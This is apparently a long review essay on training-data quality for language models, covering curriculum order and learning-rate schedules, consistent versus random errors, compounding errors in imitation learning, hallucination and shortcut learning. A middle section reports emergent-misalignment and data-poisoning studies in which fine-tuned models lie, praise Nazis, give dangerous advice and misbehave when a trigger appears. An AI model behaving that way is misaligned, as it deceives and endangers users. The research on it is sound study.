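Translation researchers were ordering training data from noisy to clean before large language models became common. Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, but in pairs collected from the web, one sentence is often not a translation of the other. In *Denoising Neural Machine Translation Training with Trusted Data and Online Data Selection* (2018), Wang, Watanabe and colleagues used a small trusted set to estimate the noise in each pair. They trained first on all the pairs and then on increasingly clean selections, which gave large improvements on very noisy data. Because the later stages left out the noisiest pairs, the gains came from filtering as well as order.

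Midtraining follows a similar plan on a larger scale. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Bilibili trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model on 2.8 trillion tokens. For the last 400 billion tokens, the developers lowered the learning rate and greatly increased the share of books, encyclopedias, academic papers and other selected material. They also added examples of instructions and responses. A second model, trained the same way but without the instruction data, averaged 50.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 64.9 for the first.

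A modest change near the end of training can have a large effect on test scores. It need not have the same effect on ability, and Li and colleagues warn that instruction data inflate benchmark results. Midtraining data also tend to be more specialised than web text, with more mathematics and code. A midtrained model may therefore do better on a mathematics test because it saw more mathematics late in training, rather than because the late data were cleaner.

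In a more direct test of position, Bergsma and colleagues trained models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mixture with extra code. They trained ten models for each learning-rate schedule and put the code mixture in a different tenth of the run each time. They compared the models' loss on held-out text from the same mixture. The best position was usually late, and it gave a lower loss than spreading the mixture evenly through training. But when the learning rate fell sharply after 70% of the run, the best position was before the fall.

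### How the learning rate changes the answer

In the simplest form of training, each step changes the parameters by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ,

where gₜ is the direction of change computed from the current batch and ηₜ is the learning rate. A high learning rate makes a batch count for more, and also makes the parameters jump around more. Developers therefore usually lower the rate towards the end so that the model can settle. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, show how much this can save. A model whose learning rate fell in a straight line to zero reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter than the same model did after 200 when its rate fell only to a tenth of the peak.

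But if the best data come last, they arrive when the training updates are smallest. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, using a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens sorted by their score from the DCLM quality classifier. Their standard schedule lowered the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.00001, so a page at the end moved the parameters roughly one three-hundredth as far as it would have at the peak. With a constant learning rate, sorting from worst to best clearly beat random order. The advantage shrank when the rate fell for longer or to a lower level.

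Luo and colleagues recovered the advantage by lowering the learning rate only to about a third of its peak and averaging the parameters from several late points in training. Averaging steadies the model much as a falling learning rate does, but without making the last updates tiny. These changes and worst-to-best order together raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.64% over random order with a standard schedule. However, they measured loss on high-quality text similar to the data at the end of the sorted run, so the loss results may favour putting those data last.

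*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a complete reversal. The experiment started with a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued training it on another 21 billion tokens, a mix of web text and mathematics. It kept the amount of mathematics fixed and varied how concentrated it was. For example, if mathematics makes up 10% of the data, it can fill the last 10% of the run or make up half of the last 20%.

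| Learning rate during continued training | Arrangement with the lowest loss on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Falls throughout | Mathematics starts earlier, mixed with web text |
| Constant | Mathematics comes last, with no web text |

The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics began and lowering it only towards the end. Concentrating the mathematics at the end raised the loss on web text under both learning-rate schedules in the table. Finishing training on only validated data might similarly make a model worse at everything else.

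Another option is to change the batch size. Smaller batches give more updates from the same amount of text, and clean text makes each small batch more reliable. Zhu and colleagues therefore reduced the batch size when the good data began and raised it again near the end. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this improved average accuracy by 1.70 points over a common schedule that holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it.

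The learning rate may also explain why late training on mathematics exercises helped Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. Meta suggested that the larger model could already reason well enough without them. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate already close to zero, so the model could hardly have learned anything from the exercises.

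### Could a validated start still help?

Under the strict claim, the messiest data would come last, when a model retains the most unless its learning rate is already very low. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar when they sorted text by how well another language model predicted it. The least predictable text, which is often garbled as well as difficult, came last. Their model improved quickly at first but got worse towards the end, which they attribute to noise in the last part of the data. A falling learning rate might have limited this damage. The strict claim is therefore more likely to hold with a conventional falling learning rate than with a constant one, because the model takes large steps on the validated data and small steps on the messy data.

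The order also matters less if the validated data are only a small part of the total. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating the same text a few times does little harm, so a developer could use a validated set at the beginning and again in midtraining. The first pass might help the model learn from the web text, as the formal first stages did, and the second would refresh what it had forgotten. Validated data could still be valuable under this plan, but using them twice conflicts with the idea that a model needs them only once, at the start.

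A test of starting with validated data would also need copies of the model that get that data last. Each order would have to be run with both a constant and a falling learning rate, because the schedule could otherwise determine which order scores better. Even then, a better score after pretraining may not last through post-training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters pretrained with a constant learning rate did better after fine-tuning than models whose rate had fallen, even though a falling rate is the standard way to reach a low pretraining loss.

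## Do wrong examples teach a model wrong rules?

Scattered mistakes mostly make a model less certain, but a mistake that many documents repeat can become a rule that the model applies elsewhere. Repeated mistakes can therefore support the case for validated data. The case for putting clean data last assumes that errors are random and cancel out, which can be true of scattered mistakes.

### Ninety right answers and ten wrong ones

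Suppose a corpus contains 100 answers to the sum 17 + 25. Ninety give 42, and ten give 32 because their writers forgot to carry the one. If a model gives 42 a probability of p and 32 the rest, its average loss on these answers is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = 0.9. A model that was certain of 42 would have an infinite loss on the ten wrong answers. Training therefore doesn't discard the errors or let them take over. It pushes the model to reproduce their frequency.

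The answer a user gets depends on how the software picks from these probabilities. Sampling picks at random in proportion to them, so it gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. Greedy decoding picks the most likely answer, so it always gives 42. When most of the answers are wrong, the result also depends on whether the wrong answers match each other.

| Answers in the corpus | Wrong when sampling | Wrong when choosing the likeliest |
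|---|---|---|
| 90 right, 10 different errors | 10% | 0% |
| 90 right, 10 identical errors | 10% | 0% |
| 40 right, 60 different errors | 60% | 0% |
| 40 right, 60 identical errors | 60% | 100% |

In the third row, each wrong answer has a probability of only 1%, so 42 still comes first with 40%.

A setting called temperature allows for something between plain sampling, which is a temperature of 1, and choosing the likeliest answer, which is a temperature near zero. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. In the case with ten errors, this cuts the error rate from 10% to 1.2% if the errors are identical and to 0.1% if they are all different.

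The ten errors also do less harm if they come from a recognisable source. If all ten are on one forum and the forum's name appears before each answer, the model can learn to answer 32 after that name and 42 everywhere else. If they are spread across the web with nothing to distinguish them, the model assigns 32 a probability of 10% everywhere.

A real model also learns from other sums. If it has learned addition from thousands of correct examples, it may answer 42 even when most answers to this sum are wrong. But forgetting to carry, unlike a typing error, is a method that can be applied to any sum, so a model could learn it as a rule and use it on sums that were not in its training data.

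### Truth or consistency?

Krestnikov trained models on one right and one wrong solution to each problem. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected if it had copied the training frequencies. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem followed a single false rule, the right answer got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. This small shortfall came mostly from the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings get more probability. Where both solutions had the same length, the right answer got 46.7% to 49.3%.

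Larger models did not do better. At five sizes from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right answer got 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a single false rule.

The difference also appeared in the models' written answers. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on a false rule.

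When wrong solutions outnumbered right ones, they misled models more if they followed a consistent rule than if their errors were random. With 60% of solutions following the false rule, a small model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and with 80% it did so in 90%. When random errors outnumbered right answers by four to one, a model with 86 million parameters still gave the right answer 36% of the probability, more than the 20% it would have given by matching how often each answer appeared.

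The same thing happened with ordinary text. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of real and altered paragraphs favoured the real version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

These models apparently favour whatever they can predict, and correct answers have an advantage only when the errors are inconsistent. But consistency may not be the whole explanation. In one experiment, the false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The right answer still got 55.6% of the probability in a model with 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Krestnikov claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the right answer's advantage grew as false rules became more complicated, but withdrew the claim after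 finding that the scoring method had produced the effect.

### Learning from bad players

If scattered errors mostly cancel out, a model should be able to outperform the people whose work it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in online games, limiting each model to games by players rated up to 1000 (roughly beginner level), 1300 or 1500. With a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500.

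Beginners make different blunders, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move a particular beginner would choose. In the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 23% to 30%. The effect was small in most positions and large in a few. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at temperature 1 could not have had this effect. If every player contributes equally to the data, a perfectly trained model reproduces their average, which cannot be better than the best of them.

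The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players make more similar mistakes, which a majority vote cannot remove. The higher-rated group's moves in common positions were indeed less varied, though this is only a correlation.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts about an invented world and had random false beliefs about the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text by these writers. With greedy decoding, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, although about four in five of its training statements were false. With plain sampling, its accuracy was close to that of a single writer.

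People's mistakes are rarely so independent. If most people believe the same myth about tax law, a majority vote returns the myth. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still learn the truth if people write more about subjects they know. If 95 people who believe the myth each repeat it once, and five tax lawyers each write 40 correct explanations, the correct version outnumbers the myth 200 to 95. In a simulation of this kind, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough writers and they mostly kept to what they knew. But the writers' errors were apparently still random, so the simulation did not include a myth that most of them shared.

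Knowing who wrote each item can also help. *REALM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that estimates each annotator's reliability from their identity alone, without quality ratings. It treats each label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess, which does not describe an annotator who consistently applies a false rule.

### Errors that ruin the steps after them

After a blunder, a chess player still tries to find good moves in the new position, so the rest of the game remains useful for training. In a long calculation, though, one error can make all the later steps useless.

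Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of error in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. They trained small models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by seven, writing out the intermediate results. In the noisy demonstrations, each token had a 20% chance of being corrupted, and every token after the first error was random. If a solution had 31 tokens, about one demonstration in 1,000 would be free of errors. A model that only imitated these demonstrations learned nothing, even after more than a million of them.

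Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to

(1 − η)^−(H + 2),

where η is the error rate per step and H is the number of steps. For 31 steps, this factor is about 1.4 at an error rate of 1% and about 1,600 at 20%. A few such errors are therefore affordable in short tasks but not in long ones.

This result supports the premise that invalid inputs do lasting harm, but better data is not the only remedy. The same unreliable teacher worked well when the model wrote its own solution and the teacher suggested what should come next at each point. Each error then affected only one suggestion, and most suggestions were right. With a training method designed for this kind of noise, the model reached perfect accuracy.

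*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports similar evidence from pretraining. Noise that flipped only the final answers in the pretraining data changed the starting point for later reinforcement learning but had little effect on how many examples it needed. Noise in every token compounded through long chains of reasoning.

### Fine-tuning on flawed reasoning

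In most real data, bad solutions are neither wholly random nor the product of one false rule. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, December 2025) tested how much flawed reasoning a model can tolerate in its training data. The researchers fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems. A larger model wrote most of these solutions. For the flawed ones, the researchers asked it to make the reasoning completely wrong, and it invented formulas and false lemmas.

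| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% |
| Written by a model, with right final answers | 23% |
| The same, with 25% replaced by flawed solutions | 18% |
| The same, with 50% replaced | 14% |
| The same, with 75% replaced | 12% |
| Flawed solutions only | 8% |

The model trained with 25% flawed solutions did about as well as the one trained on human solutions. Training only on flawed solutions gave an accuracy just 9 percentage points lower than training on human solutions, which seems to show a high tolerance for errors in the training data.

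But the human solutions are a weak baseline. The model fine-tuned on them scored 17%, and the original model scored the same when its prompt contained four worked examples. Fine-tuning on flawed solutions alone gave 8%, which is 15 points lower than fine-tuning on correct solutions by the same larger model. It was also worse than not fine-tuning at all, since the original model scored 12% without any examples.

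Chandra and colleagues attribute the weak result for human solutions to a style unlike the model's own. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% when the larger model reworded those solutions. Comparing human solutions with flawed ones therefore mixes the effects of correctness and style. The comparison is cleaner for Countdown, a number puzzle, because the larger model wrote all the solutions. Gemma scored 36% after training on solutions with right answers and 16% with wrong ones.

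A solution can still be useful when its final answer is wrong. Researchers examined ten mathematical solutions with wrong final answers and ten with right ones. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. A checker that tested only final answers would have rejected the six mostly sound solutions and kept the four flawed ones.

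These results all come from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Gemma had learned a good deal of mathematics before it trained on the flawed solutions, which may be why it tolerated errors. The results don't show what would happen to a model trained from scratch on flawed reasoning alone.

### Bad code and bad conduct

The best evidence that bad examples can teach a model a general rule also comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. About 6,000 examples were enough to change how the models behaved in conversations unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated and extended this work. They describe models that praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on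 secure code did not behave this way.

Researchers call such behaviour misaligned, meaning it conflicts with what the developers intended. Training on other subjects can also cause it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

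Another of Betley and colleagues' experiments suggests that the broad misconduct depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, not just on the flaws in the code. They used almost the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user wanted it for a security course, and the misconduct largely disappeared. The flaws cannot explain the difference, because both sets had them. In the original set the assistant put a user at risk without warning, while in the new one it helped with a lesson.

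*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the misconduct to a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning and resembles a character the model can play. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the misconduct rate from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never trained on the bad examples raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The bad examples therefore seem to have strengthened something the model had already learned in pretraining, rather than taught it faulty logic piece by piece.

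It is still unclear why the change is so broad. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) offers one explanation, that general misconduct is a more stable solution with a lower loss than misconduct limited to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open because the competing explanations rest on different models and data. It also notes that insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things.

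### Good examples can hide the damage

A large amount of good data does not always cancel out a small amount of bad data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

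Insecure code had a stronger effect. When it made up 20% of the fine-tuning data and the rest was helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 22.3% when the model was also told to format its answer as Python code. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

Later training on good data did not fully remove the problem either. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code examples. This gives some support to the premise that early learning lasts, although both stages were fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

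Labelling the bad examples also did not fully solve the problem. The original study had found no broad misconduct in models trained on insecure code that was requested for a security course. Dubiński and colleagues found it in GPT-4.1 when they stated in their test questions that the task was for educational purposes. A model may learn from a label when to behave badly, and a similar label can then trigger that behaviour. This is a problem for any plan that relies on labelling doubtful text, though labels such as Bengio's, which mark whether a claim is established, may work differently from a request for insecure code.

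The same risk applies to the forum with the wrong sums. A model that has learned to give 32 only on that forum may also give it to a user who writes in a similar style. An agent that opens files and web pages could come across such cues by accident.

These experiments are small and artificial, and none tested pretraining. Dubiński and colleagues argue that the results may still apply to pretraining, because bad examples in a large corpus are also mixed with many more good ones. Research on data poisoning cited by Krestnikov suggests that a small and nearly constant number of planted documents can install a behaviour in a language model.

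### Errors that a checker accepts

Wrong examples are most likely to teach a wrong rule when they are consistent, repeated and not marked as errors. Formal validation may not remove such examples. In the earlier JSON example, the parser rejected only fragments with scattered faults and forum posts that pointed out the errors they contained. Suppose 300 of the 900 files it accepted had copied the same outdated server address from a popular tutorial. That error would be consistent, repeated and unmarked.

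A calculator would catch every addition error caused by a forgotten carry, but a checker would pass poisonous recipes unless someone had given it a list of poisons. Insecure code can similarly compile and pass its tests, although a security scanner might catch some of it.

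## Why do agents trained on flawless examples still make errors?

An agent would still make errors even if a perfect checker had removed every flawed example from its training data, including insecure code and poisonous recipes. Its own mistakes would lead it into situations that the flawless examples don't cover. The training data would also lack facts that the agent later needs, and more than one rule would fit the examples, so the agent could learn the wrong one.

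### How one slip leads to more

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy what an expert does in each situation. Pretraining is similar, with writers as the experts. The examples contain only situations that the expert reached, but the agent also faces situations that its own actions create. A self-driving car trained on perfect driving has seen no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. If it drifts there, it may steer badly and drift further.

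Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the agent picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, and that the task takes T steps. If each wrong step costs one point, the agent's expected cost is at most

expert's cost + T²ε.

Until the agent makes its first mistake, it only encounters situations that the expert would have reached, so its chance of a mistake at each step averages at most ε. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the training examples may no longer cover the agent's situation, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, up to T steps. The average number of wrong steps is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1%, this limit is 0.1 wrong steps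 in a 10-step task and 10 in a 100-step task.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which mistakes do grow as they would in the worst case. In a simple version, an agent must write the same binary digit repeatedly by copying the last one, and it miscopies 1% of the time. After a miscopy, it keeps copying the wrong digit until another miscopy corrects it. On a test that always supplies the right previous digit, as measurements of held-out loss do, the agent is wrong 1% of the time. When it works from its own output, it makes about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100.

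### Asking the expert about the agent's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works in rounds:

1. Train the agent on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the agent attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to the data, train a new agent on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

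In DAgger, the agent trains on the situations that followed its own wrong actions, paired with the right action, and is never trained to copy the wrong ones. A checker could accept all of those right actions, but a rule that rejected any record containing a mistake would discard the records that DAgger adds.

With this method, the limit on the agent's expected cost becomes roughly

expert's cost + uTε,

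where ε is now the error rate in situations that the agent itself reaches. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course at a cost of three points, an error rate of 0.1% adds at most about 0.3 points to a 100-step task, compared with 10 under the earlier limit. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a file, even the expert may be unable to recover. In such tasks u can be as large as T, and DAgger's theoretical advantage disappears.

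The guarantee also requires an expert who can answer questions throughout training, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. The agent must be able to learn a single rule that works well in all the situations collected, or ε will stay high. The proof also assumes a simpler learning problem than training a neural network.

DAgger worked well in a racing game where the agent had to steer from images of the track. An agent trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the agent stopped falling off the track. For long calculations, Sriraman and colleagues similarly had a teacher suggest the next step in the model's own solutions. Developers can also put mistakes and recoveries directly into the training data, which the next section covers.

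### Why the quadratic limit may be too pessimistic

The quadratic limit assumes that the error rate per step is the same however long the task is. But longer demonstrations contain more evidence about what the expert does, so this rate may fall as tasks get longer.

Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the agent chooses from a fixed list of candidate rules that includes the expert's. The agent picks a rule that reproduces every demonstration in full. The formula that Balcan and colleagues used for learned verifiers then applies, with each whole demonstration counted as one example. With a million candidates, about 1,840 demonstrations are enough to be 99% confident that the agent will depart from the expert's path in at most 1% of runs. The same number is enough whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. Over T steps, the agent's expected loss is then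 at most 0.01T above the expert's, a bound that grows only linearly with the length of the task. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to answer questions about the agent's mistakes.

Theorists have since extended results of this kind to the loss that language models minimise. These results are perhaps the best theoretical support for flawless demonstrations, since random errors that spoil all the later steps can make the number of demonstrations needed grow exponentially, as Sriraman and colleagues found. However, the calculation assumes that the right rule is among the candidates, and it fails for actions such as turning a steering wheel, where the agent never matches the expert's angle exactly and small differences can grow at every step. Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so they are closer to the case where the calculation holds.

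### What recovery is worth

An agent that can repair its slips can afford to make more of them. If it slips with probability s at each step and repairs a share r of its slips, the share of T-step tasks that it finishes without an unrepaired slip is

(1 − s(1 − r))ᵀ.

The table uses a slip rate of 1%.

| Steps in the task | Finished without failure, no slips repaired | Finished without failure, 80% repaired |
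|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

Repairing 80% of slips has the same effect as making only a fifth as many. Training only on validated data could therefore make an agent less reliable even if it made slips rarer. Suppose it halved the slip rate from 1% to 0.5% per step, but the agent had never trained on a repair and fixed only 40% of its slips. That agent would finish 74% of 100-step tasks without failure, compared with 82% for an agent that slipped twice as often but repaired 80% of its slips.

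These figures assume that slips and repairs are independent from one step to the next, which is unlikely. If the agent never slipped on half of its tasks and had a 2% slip rate on the other half, the average rate would still be 1%. But without repairs, it would finish about 57% of 100-step tasks without a slip, rather than 37%. Repairs may also become harder as mistakes accumulate. An agent that has misread a file may check all its later work against that misreading and miss other slips as a result.

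### False statements from true text

A model can also produce a false statement without having made an earlier mistake. Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this has a statistical cause unrelated to data quality. Kalai and colleagues later generalised the argument by comparing writing true statements with recognising them.

They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the distribution of the training text and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take the test. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

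error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classes as valid and the share of the training distribution those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability could lower its loss by rescaling their probabilities.

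For example, suppose a text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often, but the training sample covers only 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model learns the 800 dates and spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over every possible date for the other 200 people. On the test, it misclassifies those 200 people's true birthdays, which are 20% of the true half and so 10% of the whole. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, since one guess in 365 is correct by chance.

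Nothing in the training sample was false. The model could avoid errors by only repeating the 800 dates it had learned, but it would then give them 100% of its probability even though they make up only 80% of the text. δ would then be 20%, and the inequality would no longer guarantee any errors.

The proof considers both kinds of mistake the model can make on the test. If it accepts a falsehood, it has assigned that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, it has assigned them little probability, at most |V|/|E| in total. But a calibrated model must assign all the rejected statements, true and false together, about as much probability as the training text does, so most of that probability must fall on falsehoods.

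### Why facts that appear once matter

Nobody knows how many facts a corpus leaves out, but the number that appear only once gives an estimate. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next sighting will be of a new species. Kalai and colleagues use the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, to estimate how often a model will have to produce a fact it has never encountered. The model may have memorised the facts that appear once, but their number still indicates how many others are missing.

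This is the basis for the earlier claim that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear only once. The exact theorem is weaker for small collections, because it subtracts

(35 + 6 ln N)/√N,

where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed successor to their earlier paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast such facts with grammar and spelling, which a model can learn as rules, and with country capitals, which appear many times in training data. The argument therefore applies less to an agent that writes proofs than to one that answers questions about people. But even a programming agent needs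 arbitrary facts, such as a server address or the name of a function in a rarely used library.

A model trained on flawless text will also make errors if it can't represent the right rule. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after both. If the two openings are equally common and the model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong half the time.

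### Saying "I don't know"

A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucinations inevitable only for base models.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that removing all errors from the pretraining data and adding examples of "I don't know" would not prevent most hallucinations. One reason is probably that writers say "I don't know" when they lack a fact, but the model lacks different facts. A base model that copies how often writers say it has not learned when it should say it itself.

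Post-training can teach this more directly if the scoring penalizes wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

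Ordinary accuracy scores discourage abstaining when unsure. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell because some of the withheld answers were right. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard.

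### Objections to the statistical account

In the forum post *Paper close reading*, which covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, the author suspects that the link between writing true statements and recognising them may be trivial, and doubts that arbitrary facts are the main cause of hallucinations. In one example, a chatbot solving x² + 2x − 1 = 0 correctly reaches x + 1 = ±√2, but then concludes that x = 1 ± √2 instead of −1 ± √2. This is a mistake in reasoning rather than a missing fact, and reasoning is also what matters most in many agent tasks. The 2025 paper's inequality covers errors of any kind, but its estimate based on facts that appear once does not apply to this one.

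The post's author also asks why, if benchmarks reward guessing, leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their benchmark scores keep rising. When the author asked for Kalai's birthday, an example from the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both said they did not know. A DeepSeek model invented a date three times but admitted ignorance when the prompt explicitly offered that option. This is a good objection to the idea that benchmarks make hallucination persist. It doesn't affect the result about pretraining, since all these models had been through post-training.

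*Innovation* (2026) questions the definition of a hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, which has no independent notion of truth and counts as a fact only what the source of the training text could contain. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. By this standard, an agent trained on a library of proofs would hallucinate whenever it found a correct proof that was not in the library. The 2025 inequality avoids this problem by defining valid statements separately.

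*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines hallucination in terms of a model of the world and treats the focus on calibration as a rival view. It notes that looking facts up does not help when the answer has to be inferred, and that a model can misread a correct source. For an agent that works mostly from files and web pages, these errors of inference and reading may be more common than made-up facts, such as a false birthday.

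### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose an agent trains on thousands of correct sums, such as 12 + 34 = 46 and 21 + 53 = 74, none of which involves carrying. These examples fit both proper addition and a rule that adds each column separately and never carries. An agent that learns the second rule will answer 32 to 17 + 25, instead of 42. A model might learn the same false rule from a forum full of wrong sums, but this agent learned it from correct ones.

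A larger data set rules out more of the rules a model could learn, but rarely leaves only one. For example, a model might have to learn a rule that answers yes or no to each string of ten binary digits. There are 1,024 such strings, so a thousand different checked examples leave 24 undecided, and 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million, agree with every example. Checking the examples can't show which rule is right, because all of these rules fit them. The model's answers on the other 24 strings depend on which rules it learns most easily.

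Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this with logic problems in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem listed some facts and if-then rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. A program worked out the answers, so the training data contained no errors. The researchers generated problems either by picking facts and rules at random and then computing the answers, or by picking the answers first and then choosing facts and rules to fit.

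BERT, an early transformer from 2018, was almost always right on new problems generated in the same way as its training data. It did much worse on problems generated in a second way, and on some of them its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers proved that some setting of BERT's parameters would solve every problem, so the model was large enough for the task, but it had learned to rely on shortcuts. For instance, a statement is more likely to follow when a problem lists more rules, so counting the rules gives a better-than-chance guess without any reasoning. The researchers could remove this pattern from the data, but they considered it impractical to remove all such patterns at once.

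Newer models learn shortcuts too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, its answers implied a wrong law, which changed depending on the sample of solar systems.

A model that has learned a shortcut may work well until a slip takes it off its usual path. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys that all followed real streets. A model trained on the shortest routes gave valid directions nearly every time, but when the researchers forced a detour at 1% of turns, only about two-thirds of its routes were valid. The street map they reconstructed from its directions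 included streets that do not exist. A model trained on random drives through the city coped better with detours. Its training routes were just as valid but much less efficient, and they probably covered more of the places where a detour could leave a driver.

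## Does training on mistakes and their corrections beat error-free training?

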